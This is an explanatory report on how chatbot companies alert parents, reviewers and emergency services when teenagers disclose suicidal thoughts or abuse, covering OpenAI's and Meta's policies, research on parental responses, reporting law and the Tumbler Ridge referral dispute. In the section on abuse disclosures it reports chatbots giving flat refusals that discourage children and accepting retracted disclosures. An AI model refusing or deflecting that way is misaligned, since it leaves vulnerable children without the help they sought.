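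The link also ends when OpenAI identifies the teenager as 18 or older, and OpenAI notifies both the teenager and the parent. If the software mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult, her parent stops receiving alerts until someone corrects the mistake and she accepts a new invitation.

### How the companies compare

The table summarizes what OpenAI and Meta have disclosed about these choices.

| Design choice | OpenAI | Meta |
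|---|---|---|
| Accounts treated as a teenager's | Stated age of 13 to 17, or an estimate that the user is under 18 | Teen Accounts |
| How a parent links | Invitation by email or phone number, which the other person accepts | Instagram's supervision tools |
| Check that the adult is a parent | None described | None described |
| Topics | Serious self-harm concerns, disordered eating, and accounts closed over violence | Suicide and self-harm |
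| Contents | Type of concern and sources of help, without the transcript | Warning that the teenager may be at risk, with expert resources; no mention of quotations |
| Channel | Email, text message or push notification | Not disclosed |
| Speed | Aims for an hour from the prompt | Not disclosed |
| Whether the teenager is told | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Who can switch alerts off | The parent, or either person by unlinking | Not disclosed |

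Meta's announcement mostly describes how the company detects a crisis and leaves out most of what happens after a reviewer decides to alert someone. OpenAI has disclosed much more, so parents can at least see the weaknesses of its design.

Other companies have given parents different kinds of control. Character.AI's parental controls launched with a weekly email to parents that summarized how long their teenager had used the app and which characters she had talked to. Parents might learn from this that their child spends five hours a day with one character, but not that she told it she wanted to die. In November 2025, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats, which removes much of the need for alerts, but only for teenagers whose age it knows. Google let parents manage younger children's access to Gemini through Family Link, its parental control app. Controls over access and time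 can't replace a crisis alert, because a child can be in danger even during a short, permitted session.

Apps built for teenagers' mental health can prepare to alert parents more easily than general chatbots can. Families who sign up for one expect it to deal with distress, so the app can ask for a parent's phone number and explain its confidentiality rules before the first conversation. A general chatbot has to persuade families to prepare for a crisis when they signed up for something else, such as help with chemistry homework.

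### How many teenagers an alert helps

An alert helps only if every step before it works. The share of teenagers in crisis whom it helps is

coverage = recognised × linked × detected × confirmed × delivered × acted on

Each term is the share of teenagers who get through that step, out of those who got through the previous one. The calculation below starts with the 1,500 teenagers in crisis from the earlier example. The shares are illustrative. Those for detection and review are the same as before, and the others are guesses.

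| Step | Share who get through | Teenagers remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The company recognizes the user as a minor | 80% | 1,200 |
| The account is linked to a parent | 20% | 240 |
| The software flags the crisis | 90% | 216 |
| A reviewer confirms it | 95% | 205 |
| The parent sees the alert in time | 85% | 174 |
| The parent responds in a way that helps | 70% | 122 |

Coverage is about 8%. Most of the steps work well, but 1,260 of the 1,500 teenagers drop out before the detector can affect whether their parents are alerted.

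Doubling the share of linked accounts, from 20% to 40%, would raise the total from 122 to 244 without any technical progress. A perfect detector would raise it to only 136, and perfect detection, review and delivery together would raise it to 168. If the true share of linked accounts is near 20%, a company should put at least as much effort into persuading families to link as into improving its classifier. It could ask every new teenage user to invite a parent, and ask again at the start of each school year.

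The share could be even lower among teenagers in crisis. Families that already talk to each other may be more likely to link accounts, while a desperate teenager who is fighting with her parents has good reasons to refuse. If only 10% of recognized teenagers in crisis had linked accounts, alerts would help 61 of them. A company therefore can't determine its coverage from its overall linking rate. It can get a better estimate by counting how many accounts with confirmed flags have a linked parent, and it could publish that figure without revealing anything about an individual child.

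Low coverage also reduces false alarms. The earlier estimate of about a thousand false alerts a week assumed that every teenager had a linked account. If only 16% are both recognized and linked, and those teenagers are typical, the number falls to about 160.

Because only 16% of teenagers have linked accounts, a company also has a financial incentive to review flags only from those accounts. It could then manage with about seven reviewers instead of 45, but nobody would read the most alarming conversations from the other 84% of teenagers, including any who needed emergency help.

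### What parents do when they find out

Parents often don't know that their child has thought about suicide. Jones, Boyd, Calkins and colleagues (2019), in *Parent-Adolescent Agreement About Adolescents' Suicidal Thoughts*, questioned 5,137 young people aged 11 to 17 and, in nearly every case, a parent. Half of the parents whose children reported thoughts of killing themselves were unaware of those thoughts. This is evidence that an alert could tell families something new, although it might only confirm what the other half already knew.

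The study also found that when parents reported that their child had such thoughts, the child denied it in nearly half the cases. A parent who asks about an alert should therefore be prepared for Maya's answer, that she is fine, which doesn't prove the alert was a false alarm.

Many parents understandably react badly at first. For *The impact of self-harm by young people on parents and families* (2016), Ferrey, Hughes, Simkin and colleagues interviewed 37 parents of young people who had harmed themselves. The parents described shock, anger and disbelief when they found out, followed by anxiety and guilt. Some became depressed, and several struggled to work full-time while being available for their child. These parents had discovered actual self-harm, so an alert about a worrying conversation may be less of a shock. But the alert comes from a company, perhaps while the parent is at work, and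 the parent may be hurt that her child confided in software instead of her.

OpenAI advises parents to check in with their teenager, ask about her immediate safety, listen without judgement and help her contact someone she trusts, a professional or a helpline. It tells them to call the emergency services if they think she may harm herself. This advice is sound, but some parts of it have stronger evidence than others.

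Good evidence supports asking a child about suicide directly, though many parents worry that mentioning it will put the idea into the child's head. *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (Gould, Marrocco, Kleinman and colleagues, 2005) reports a randomized trial of 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. Half answered a survey that included questions about suicide, and half answered one without them. Two days later, the students who had been asked about suicide were no more distressed than the others and no more likely to report suicidal thoughts. Depressed students seemed slightly less distressed if they had been asked. Answering a survey is different from talking with a frightened parent, but the result should reassure parents who are afraid to mention suicide.

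Researchers can't randomly assign how parents react, so the advice to stay calm rests more on clinical experience and on what young people say they want than on experiments. The advice is also hard to follow when an alert arrives, so a company could give parents an opening sentence, such as "I got a message that worried me, and I'm not angry."

Making the home safer may be the most useful step, because a suicidal crisis can pass quickly and a child who can't easily reach something dangerous has a better chance of surviving it. Parents will often do this if someone explains how and why. In *Lethal Means Counseling for Parents of Youth Seeking Emergency Care for Suicidality* (2016), Runyan, Becker, Brandspigel and colleagues followed families whom a hospital had advised about safe storage after a child's emergency visit. At follow-up, 76% of the parents reported that all the medicines at home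 were locked up, compared with fewer than 10% at the time of the visit. The study had no comparison group and relied on parents' reports, and an emergency visit probably motivates people more than a text message does. OpenAI's help page on parental controls doesn't mention safe storage. A line asking parents to lock up medicines and any firearms would be easy to add to every self-harm alert, and it would still be good advice if the alert was wrong.

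No published study seems to have followed families after a chatbot alert to find out whether the child got help, whether the parent made things worse or whether fewer young people harmed themselves. Existing research covers hospital visits, school surveys and parents who found out in other ways. OpenAI and Meta are best placed to do such a study. A week after each alert, they could ask the parent and the teenager separately whether the two had talked, whether the concern was real and whether the teenager had seen a professional. They could also randomly vary the alert's wording, for example by giving half of the parents a suggested sentence for opening the conversation, and compare the answers. Families who had a terrible week might be less likely to reply, so the companies would need to report how many didn't.

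## Handling disclosures of abuse and danger at home

A company that alerts a parent is relying on that parent to protect the child. But some children live with a parent who hurts them, or who would turn violent on learning what the child had said. The company therefore has to decide when to withhold an alert and whom to tell instead.

### When the parent is the wrong person to tell

Suppose a girl's account is linked to her father, who hits her. If she tells the chatbot and the company alerts him, he finds out that she has talked. He can punish her, take her phone and coach her on what to say to a teacher or social worker. Leaving her words out of the alert doesn't solve this, because he can guess what she said and can make her open the chat.

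A suicidal teenager with a violent parent is a harder case because not alerting the parent is also dangerous. Amara, a fictional 14-year-old created by Common Sense Media, warned ChatGPT that her abusive father would kill her if it contacted him, then added that this might be fine. If a company withholds the alert and does nothing else, it leaves a child like Amara alone with both the risk of suicide and the abuse.

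Whether to alert a parent depends on *q*, the probability that the parent would respond dangerously. If alerting a safe parent has a benefit of 1 and alerting a dangerous one does nine times as much harm, the expected value of an alert is (1 − *q*) − 9*q*, or 1 − 10*q*. This is better than doing nothing only if *q* is below 10%. If an aunt could give 80% as much help as a safe parent without the risk, alerting the parent is the better choice only if 1 − 10*q* > 0.8, so *q* must be below 2%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a reviewer doesn't have to believe a father is probably violent before looking for someone else to alert.

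Reviewers still can't take every such remark literally. "My dad will kill me" usually means he'll be annoyed. Some teenagers will also invent a violent parent to stop an alert, especially once they hear that it works. A company can reduce the incentive to lie by always telling another adult when it withholds an alert from a parent, so the lie changes who finds out but doesn't keep the crisis secret.

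Alerts can also reveal a teenager's sexuality or gender identity. A boy might write that he wants to die because his parents would throw him out if they knew he was gay. Quoting him in an alert would out him to them, and an alert that mentioned only suicide could still lead them to search his phone for the reason. School monitoring software has already outed students. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, 29% of LGBTQ students said it had outed them or a student they knew. Several students may have described the same incident, so the share of students outed is probably much lower.

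The reviewer shouldn't withhold an alert just because a teenager is gay or transgender. Many of these teenagers have parents who know and would help, and a blanket exception would deny them that help. The reviewer should ask whether the teenager fears a parent's reaction, and should leave sexuality and gender identity out of any alert.

### What companies say about dangerous parents

OpenAI and Meta have described their alerts without mentioning an exception for a parent who may be dangerous. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT launches parental controls and safety notifications* (2025) pointed out the omission when OpenAI's alerts began. OpenAI's help page still didn't mention an exception in August 2026, and neither did Meta's July 2026 announcement. Common Sense Media's description of the teen mental health apps that phone a parent within 15 minutes doesn't mention one either.

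The companies may have unpublished rules. OpenAI promises to share only what is needed to support the teenager's safety, which a sensible reviewer could read as permission to withhold an alert. Common Sense Media's tests don't show whether such rules exist. Amara's accounts produced no alerts, but neither did the other new accounts in the same test, including those of invented teenagers who hadn't described a violent parent.

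Meta's rule is to alert the parent when a teenager's intent is ambiguous. This is reasonable if the only doubt is whether she is suicidal, but it could make matters worse if her father may be violent, because it is safer not to tell him yet. A reviewer who has only the published rule could easily apply it in both cases.

Adults who use ChatGPT have more control over alerts than teenagers do. They can choose any adult they trust to receive alerts and can remove that person at any time. When ChatGPT detects a serious concern, it also warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them, according to OpenAI's launch announcement. A 17-year-old can link only to a parent or guardian, and OpenAI tells that person if she unlinks. A teenager whose alerts go to her abuser therefore cannot stop them by unlinking without OpenAI notifying the abuser.

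OpenAI could let teenagers nominate a second adult in a setting hidden from the linked parent. Parents might object to a company helping their child hide something from them, and an abuser outside the family could persuade a child to nominate him. A check on the nominated adult would reduce that risk, but a teenager would need to be able to complete it without involving her parents.

*Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, which describes OpenAI's instructions to its models, lists requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour among the subjects that need extra care with teenagers. That makes sense for a girl hiding her drinking, but a girl who begs ChatGPT not to tell the father who hits her has a good reason to want secrecy. The chatbot shouldn't promise her complete secrecy, because a reviewer may need to tell someone, but it also shouldn't push her to confide in her father.

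### How chatbots respond to children who disclose abuse

Children often disclose abuse indirectly, by mentioning it in passing, attributing it to a friend, or saying it and then taking it back. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) tested five such disclosures on six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They scored each of the 30 replies on a four-level scale. The top score required an open question that didn't suggest an answer, which is how specialists who interview children respond to a partial disclosure.

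None of the six chatbots gave a reply that got the top score. They did best when a child said that a named friend was being abused and asked how to keep it secret. All six recognized the harm and refused to help keep the abuse secret. When the child mentioned violence at home while asking for help with homework, none earned even the second-highest score. When a child described violence and then took it back, three still treated the disclosure as important and three accepted the retraction.

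This test is too small to rank products, since it used only one reply per chatbot to each prompt. The two researchers scored the replies themselves and initially disagreed on six, all about the abused friend. The overall pattern is still plausible, because Mock and colleagues found a similar weakness with indirect suicide risk in a far larger test.

Egal and Taskin trace the problem to how developers define safety. They examined 174 categories in 17 moderation tools, benchmarks and policies, and found none that clearly covered a child reporting harm by another person. Child abuse came up often, but as something the model mustn't write or the user mustn't request. Even a benchmark category named for domestic harm and neglect described only what the chatbot shouldn't say. *CAREBench* (2026) tests replies to vulnerable children and to people who want to harm them, and found safety gaps in every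 model. By Egal and Taskin's coding, it has no category that clearly covers such reports either.

The gap isn't universal. Verily's filter and *CRADLE Bench*, which the audit didn't include, both cover abuse, and 30 of the 174 definitions were too vague to classify. But a company that uses one of the audited moderation tools can't assume the tool will flag a child's account of being beaten. If the tool does flag the message, the software may simply block it, which would punish the child for speaking.

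Common Sense Media's results are more mixed. When its testers described a risk from another person, such as an aggressive brother, ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult. But while virtually all its replies to messages that warranted a crisis referral contained a question before ChatGPT for Teens launched, only 13% did afterwards. Most of these messages were about mental health, but a chatbot that doesn't ask questions is also unlikely to find out how a child got hurt.

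Another tester described symptoms of psychosis, then wrote that it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it still recommended speaking to an adult. Abused children often retract disclosures, sometimes because the abuser has frightened them. A company should therefore keep retracted disclosures available to reviewers and treat a retraction as a reason to look more closely.

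Professionals who work with children also object to replies that avoid prohibited content but don't help. In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners, many of them social workers, therapists or psychologists, about chatbots' replies to fictional young people facing problems such as abuse and bullying. They preferred replies that clarified the risk, gathered context and directed the child to a trusted person. They generally wanted chatbots to lead children to human help, not replace it. A flat refusal can discourage a child who was already reluctant to ask from asking again.

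### Other people a company could tell

Every alternative to the linked parent has its own problems, and the company often lacks the information it would need to contact them.

| Recipient | What they can offer | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Another trusted adult | Knows the child and may be able to take her in that night | The company has no contact details unless the child gives them, and the adult may tell the parent |
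| School counsellor | Can see the child in person, away from home | Closed at night and in the holidays, and usually has to report suspected abuse |
| Child helpline | Trained listeners who let the child decide how much to say | The child normally has to make contact, and the helpline may not know where she is |
| Child protection agency | Can investigate and, if necessary, move the child | Needs to identify the family, may not act that day and will probably question the parent |
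| Police | Can arrive quickly and stop an attack | May frighten the child, or leave her with an angry parent afterwards |

If the child can name another adult, telling that person is usually the best first choice because it gives the child some control over what happens. The chatbot can help her write to them. If she agrees, a reviewer can also contact the adult, and should ask them not to ring the parent first.

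Helplines suit children who aren't ready for anyone they know to find out. OpenAI works with one, Italy's Telefono Azzurro, which uses AI in its support services, according to OpenAI's *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots*. A company could connect its chatbot directly to a helpline, so that a child could move to a human counsellor without dialling a number or explaining everything again. This would especially help a child whose father might overhear a call.

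The child protection agency is the only recipient in the table whose main job is to decide whether a home is safe. Companies should report serious violence to it more readily than vague unhappiness, but the law usually lets them decide whether to report.

### What the law requires companies to report

Every US state requires some people to report suspected child abuse or neglect. These mandated reporters typically include teachers, doctors, social workers and childcare staff. They must report a reasonable suspicion even without proof, and can face criminal penalties if they knowingly fail to do so. Roughly 18 states extend the duty to everyone, according to the federal Child Welfare Information Gateway. In Texas and New Jersey, for example, anyone with reasonable cause to believe that a child is being abused must report it.

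A chatbot company generally isn't a mandated reporter. State laws mostly list the occupations that must report, and a chatbot isn't a licensed therapist even if it talks like one. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) noted that ChatGPT wasn't bound by the reporting rules that apply to human therapists.

The legal duties of the company's human reviewers are less certain. A reviewer in Texas who reads a clear account of abuse might have a personal duty to report it, even if the child lives in Ohio. A licensed clinician on the review team might also have one, depending on the state and on whether reading chats counts as professional work. A company should get legal advice before it hires reviewers, and should tell the reviewers who makes the report.

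Federal law imposes a much narrower reporting duty on online providers. Under section 2258A of the US criminal code, a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearing house that passes reports to the police. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of children into sexual activity. The largest providers can be fined up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report. The law doesn't require providers to search for any of these offences.

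Section 2258A therefore covers some disclosures of abuse at home but not others. If a girl uploads a sexual image that her stepfather took of her, the company must report it to NCMEC. A written description of him taking such images could also trigger the duty. If she writes that he broke her wrist, or that there has been no food in the house since Friday, the section doesn't apply. NCMEC deals with missing and sexually exploited children and doesn't assess whether a home is safe, so it can't replace a local child protection agency in those cases.

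The company may still report violence or neglect voluntarily, although privacy law can limit what it shares. US law lets communications providers give a user's messages to the authorities in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. That standard may cover a broken wrist but not months of poor meals.

Ontario, Canada, has a broader rule. Anyone there who has reasonable grounds to suspect that a child under 16 needs protection must report it immediately to a children's aid society, the local child protection agency, and can't leave the report to a colleague. Reporting is optional for 16- and 17-year-olds. The duty very likely applies to a reviewer working in Ontario, but it's less clear how it would apply to one reading the same chat from California.

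### The cost of reporting too much

Child protection agencies already receive far more reports than they confirm, which is a reason not to address these gaps by making chatbot companies report every suspicion. In 2022, US agencies investigated or otherwise assessed the circumstances of about 3.1 million children and found that about 559,000 of them, or 18%, were victims of abuse or neglect. Some of the others were probably abused too, since an agency may be unable to prove it, but many families went through the process unnecessarily.

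Child protection investigators may visit without warning, question children at school and look for injuries. Even if they find nothing, parents may afterwards avoid telling a doctor or teacher that they are struggling. Kim, Wildeman, Jonson-Reid and Drake estimated in 2017 that 37% of American children, and 53% of Black American children, are the subject of an investigation before they turn 18.

Chatbots could add many weak reports. Children often complain about their parents, and Egal and Taskin warn that a detector sensitive enough to catch real disclosures would also flag thousands of remarks like "my dad yelled at me". Suppose 50,000 of a million teenagers write something similar each week and the software mistakes 2% of these complaints for disclosures of abuse. If the company reported them all, agencies would receive 1,000 unfounded reports a week from that one product and might take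 longer to reach children in real danger.

Neglect needs particular care because it can look like poverty. A child who writes that there is nothing for dinner may have a parent who refuses to feed her, or one who hasn't been paid. An investigation could help in the first case, but in the second the family needs food. The chatbot can ask what has happened and suggest a food bank or school meals before anyone considers a report.

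Even so, a specific account of violence should not be ignored, because the child may have told only the chatbot. A reasonable policy would require a human to read every possible report and send it only if the child described a particular act, an injury or a continuing danger. That would miss some children who only hint at abuse, so the chatbot should ask an open question before the reviewer decides.

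### A decision procedure, applied to one teenager

Leo, an invented 15-year-old, lives with his father, whose account is linked to his. At ten in the evening he writes that he doesn't want to wake up tomorrow. He adds that his father "went off" last month after finding messages from Leo's boyfriend, that his ribs hurt for a week, and that his father can't find out they are back together. The company could handle it in this order:

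1. Hold the parent alert. The software finds a suicide risk and a possible danger at home, so it blocks any automatic alert and puts the conversation at the top of the review queue.

2. Check for imminent risk. The chatbot asks whether Leo is safe right now. He says that he has no plan and that his father is asleep. If he had already hurt himself, or his father were attacking him, the reviewer would contact the emergency services and warn them about the father.

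3. Ask what happened. "What happened that night?" is better than "Did your dad punch you?", because it doesn't suggest an answer. Leo says his father kicked him. The chatbot stops there, since repeated questioning could affect what he later tells a trained interviewer.

4. Decide whether to tell the father. Leo has described a recent assault, an injury and a secret that could provoke another. The chance of a violent response is well above 10%, so the reviewer cancels the alert and records why.

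5. Find another adult. Leo says he trusts his aunt, and the chatbot helps him write to her. With his agreement, the reviewer contacts her too, saying that Leo has had thoughts of suicide, that someone should be with him and that she shouldn't ring his father. The reviewer doesn't mention the boyfriend.

6. Decide whether to report the violence. An on-call clinician reads the conversation and concludes that a kick that left him in pain for a week is specific and serious enough for a report to the child protection agency, whether or not the law requires one. She asks the agency to speak to Leo away from his father. She also warns it that a private matter set off the assault, and leaves Leo to decide how much to explain.

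7. Tell Leo. He should hear what the company will report and to whom, preferably before it does so. The message should appear inside the chat and not on his lock screen, where his father might see it.

If Leo couldn't name anyone, the reviewer would offer to connect him to a helpline and ask the agency for an urgent response that night. If he had written only that his dad would kill him over a maths grade, he might answer the same open question by saying he expected only a lecture and to be grounded for the weekend. The reviewer could then alert his father about the suicidal thoughts in the usual way.

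## Contacting emergency services

A reviewer can cancel a parent alert before it goes out, as Leo's did, but nobody can undo a visit once an officer has arrived. The company also knows much less than most people who ask for a welfare check. A reviewer may have only a few frightening sentences, an email address and a guess at the city, while a worried neighbour can give the child's address and describe what she saw.

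### Judging imminent risk and trying the parent

The clearest case for contacting emergency services is a child who writes that she has already hurt herself. Otherwise the reviewer has to look for a combination of signs: she intends to act within hours, she has the means, and nobody is with her. Maya, who typed that she had picked a day, meets only part of this. If it's Tuesday and she picked Saturday, her mother has time to help and the police have no reason to come tonight. If she picked today and her mother isn't answering, the risk is imminent.

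The chatbot can ask the child whether she has done anything to hurt herself, whether she is alone and where she is. If she stops replying, she may have fallen asleep or hurt herself, so the company should decide beforehand how to treat silence. A sensible rule is to treat silence as a warning if she has just said she will hurt herself tonight, and to keep trying to reach her if she has only said something vague.

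A parent in the next room can reach a child faster than any responder, so the reviewer should normally phone the parent first, twice within about five minutes, then try any second contact. If the child has already hurt herself, one staff member should phone the parent while another calls an ambulance. Staff shouldn't assume that an earlier automated alert reached the parent, since the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers received no alerts on more than a dozen linked accounts. If home may be dangerous, the reviewer should not phone the parent and should tell the responders why.

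Many teenagers have no linked parent to contact, including 84% of those in the earlier coverage example. Under a policy of calling the authorities only when a parent can't be reached, every imminent case involving these teenagers would lead to a call.

### Finding the child

A chatbot works without knowing where its user is, so the company has to piece together a location from whatever it has.

| Source | What it can give | Why it may fail |
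|---|---|---|
| The child | An exact address | She may refuse, or leave when she realizes why the chatbot is asking |
| A linked parent | The home address | She may be somewhere else, or the parent may not answer |
| A school or payment account | The school's name or a billing address | Schools close at night, and many teenagers use a free account |
| The device's own location | A position within metres | She must have allowed the app to use it |
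| The internet address | Usually a city or region | A privacy tool or mobile network can make it look as if she is elsewhere |
| The phone company | An approximate position for her phone | The police usually have to ask for it, and they need her number |

Facebook has an advantage in locating users because many of them post from phones that share their location. Natasha Singer of The New York Times reported in 2018 that a Facebook employee had helped police in Rock Hill, South Carolina, find a man who was broadcasting a suicide attempt. The employee gave police the latitude and longitude of his phone and described the trees and a street sign in the video, details that a reviewer reading typed messages would not have had.

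Even with the child's address, a reviewer needs a direct number for the dispatch centre that covers the child's town, because a 911 call from an office in San Francisco goes to San Francisco's dispatchers. The United States has thousands of these centres, and a company with a global product needs equivalent numbers for every country where it operates, as well as staff who speak the language.

A report about a user abroad may also have to pass through several agencies. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of planning to kill his son. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which forwarded the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Each extra step can add delay, so a company should find out the quickest route in each country beforehand.

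Whether police will carry out a welfare check also depends on local practice. Under a policy called Right Care, Right Person, police forces in England refuse many requests for these checks unless there is an immediate risk of death or serious harm. If a reviewer says only that a teenager "seems very low", the police may not send anyone.

When Sam Altman first raised the idea of alerting authorities, he said it was unclear which ones OpenAI could notify or what information it might share to locate somebody, according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*. A company could solve part of this problem by inviting parents to add a phone number and home address when they link accounts, but that would create a database of children's addresses that would attract thieves. Asking only for the town would carry less risk and still identify the right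 dispatch centre.

### Choosing the responder and what to tell them

An ambulance should go to a child who may be injured. Police are the better choice if somebody in the house is violent, if there is a weapon, or if nobody else can get there quickly. A mobile crisis team, usually mental health workers who travel to the person, suits a child who is suicidal but hasn't acted and is willing to talk. But many places have no such team at 2 a.m., and a team that takes two hours to arrive is little use in an emergency. In the United States, the reviewer may be able to ask a local crisis centre what is available while a colleague phones the parent.

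The responders need to know the child's name and age, where she is and how certain the company is of that, what she said she would do and when, and whether she is hurt. They should also be told who else is at home, whether she knows someone is coming, and how to call the reviewer back, but they don't need the transcript.

A summary can still mislead if it leaves out the chatbot's half of the conversation. The Brazilian farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his queries, without ChatGPT's replies. A teenager's sentence about dying could be her next line in a story that the chatbot started. The reviewer should mention any such doubt. If the reviewer doesn't know whether there is a weapon, they should say so, because officers who expect one may arrive with weapons drawn.

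When help is due to have arrived, the reviewer should call the dispatcher to confirm that it did. The dispatcher may refuse to say more, for good privacy reasons, so the company should also contact the family a few days later to ask what happened. Otherwise it won't know how many of its emergency calls were warranted.

### What Meta and OpenAI do now

In 2017, Facebook began using software to scan posts and live videos for signs of suicide. The software also scans comments, since a friend who writes "Are you OK?" has often noticed something. Human reviewers decide whether to involve the emergency services. In November 2017, the company said it had worked with responders on more than 100 welfare checks in the previous month. A year later, it put the annual figure at about 3,500. Meta made more than 19,000 referrals in 2025, or about 52 a day.

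The increase may reflect better detection, a lower threshold or a different way of counting. Meta hasn't published how many of the 19,000 people were in danger, how many were under 18 or what happened after the visits. In one of Singer's examples, Facebook told police in an Ohio town that a woman had posted that she would kill herself when she got home. An officer found her, and she denied it. He told her that she had to go to a hospital, either voluntarily or in custody, and drove her there. He may have saved her life or forced a woman who was safe into a psychiatric evaluation.

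Meta said in July 2026 that it was "building the ability" to contact emergency services about Meta AI conversations, but gave no launch date. Doing this for chats will be harder than for posts, because private conversations have no comments from friends.

OpenAI's position has changed several times. In August 2025, the company said in an explanation of how it handled crises that it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. The next month, Altman promised in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them, would contact the authorities in a case of imminent harm. When parent alerts launched at the end of September, OpenAI was still working out how and when to contact the authorities.

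No public evidence shows that OpenAI has finished developing a procedure for contacting emergency services about self-harm. In its April 2026 account of its safety work, OpenAI says it notifies police about imminent and credible risks to other people. For self-harm, it describes hotlines, parent alerts and advice to seek emergency help. On its help page for parents, OpenAI tells them to contact emergency services themselves and warns that alerts "are not real-time monitoring". Neither document rules out a call from OpenAI, so the company may have an unpublished procedure, but parents would be unwise to count on it.

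Police can also contact the company, for instance when they are looking for a missing teenager. OpenAI received 10 emergency requests for user data from authorities in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. In the first half of 2026 it received 28, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. These figures cover every kind of emergency, and OpenAI may have refused a request only because it was badly documented.

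### How crisis lines decide

For decades, crisis lines have had to decide when to send emergency services, and they rarely send them. Counsellors at the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the national crisis line in the United States, must look for the least invasive way to keep a person safe and seek that person's cooperation first. They can send emergency services without consent only if the risk is imminent and the person can't or won't help to reduce it. The federal agency that funds the line says that fewer than 2% of contacts lead to emergency services being sent, sometimes with the person's consent.

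Counsellors can often get a caller's consent even in the most dangerous cases. Gould, Lake, Munfakh and colleagues (2016) studied reports on 491 calls to the Lifeline's predecessor from people counsellors judged to be at imminent risk. Counsellors sent help without the caller's collaboration in about a quarter of these calls. In most of the others, the caller worked with the counsellor on a plan to stay safe. Some services, such as Trans Lifeline, a peer support line for transgender people, don't call emergency services without the caller's consent.

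The 2% figure can be used to estimate roughly how many requests a chatbot company might make. In the example with one million teenagers, reviewers confirm about 1,282 real crises a week. If 2% of those need responders, the company would make about 26 requests a week. But reviewers also wrongly confirm about 999 harmless conversations, and if even 1% of those lead to a visit, police or paramedics would go to about 10 more homes. More than a quarter of the visits would then be to children who were never in crisis. This is a good reason to have a second person check every emergency request, provided that the check takes only a minute or two.

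A crisis counsellor can hear the child's voice and keep asking questions for an hour. A chatbot company could get much of this benefit by connecting the child to a crisis line before calling anyone else. The child may agree to an ambulance or give an address when a person asks. If the child refuses the transfer or the counsellor loses contact, the reviewer can still call emergency responders.

### The threshold dispute over Tumbler Ridge

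An attack in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, did more than any other case to change OpenAI's rules about involving the police. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then killed an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at her former school, and died by suicide. The attack also injured 27 people, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

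OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, when she was 17 or 18. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) reports that the company's software flagged her conversations several times in June 2025 and that employees debated whether to tell Canadian police. The company's leaders decided the conversations didn't meet its threshold.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government, writing that reviewers had considered a referral but "did not identify credible and imminent planning". British Columbia, which sued OpenAI and Altman in September, alleges instead that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026).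 The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal.

Both sides therefore agree that the software worked and that the conversations were alarming enough for a ban, but they disagree about whether they were alarming enough to justify calling the police. The public hasn't been able to judge because OpenAI refused to give the province the chat history, as the province's attorney general complained in Weichel (2026), *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. That should change soon, because in early December a California judge ordered the conversations made public, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

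The requirement that a threat be "imminent" may be a large part of why the police weren't told. The attack was eight months away, so a reviewer who took the word literally in June 2025 could have been right to decide against a referral. Imminence is a good test for deciding whether to send someone to a house that night. But police can also spend weeks finding out whether a person who may be preparing for violence has access to guns, so imminence is a poor test for deciding whether to tell them about that person. Canadian police had already visited the family's home over mental health concerns, so a referral might have added to what they knew, though nobody can say whether it would have prevented the attack.

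The ban also made OpenAI lose track of her. She opened a second account, which the company found only after the police had published her name. Closing a dangerous person's account without telling anyone takes a tool away from them, but it also removes the company's best chance of noticing that they are getting worse.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so reviewers can now refer a user who hasn't mentioned all three of a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun revising the criteria months before her letter, and that it would refer the June 2025 account if it found that account today. She promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return and periodic reviews of the detection thresholds. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* says Altman apologized in April for the failure to report. It also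 describes a bill that would make companies disclose their criteria for notifying police.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say which countries were involved or how many referrals led to charges. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing those numbers.

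After Tumbler Ridge, it is hard to say how much more companies should report to the police, because most of the added reports could be about harmless people. Suppose that 10 of 100 million users are planning an attack, and that after human review a company reports all 10 along with one harmless user in every 100,000. The police would get 1,010 reports, 1,000 of them about harmless users. With many lives at stake, odds of one in a hundred could still justify a quiet inquiry, but they would not justify an armed raid. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reported that experts were urging the government to be cautious for a related reason, the risk of corporate and state surveillance.

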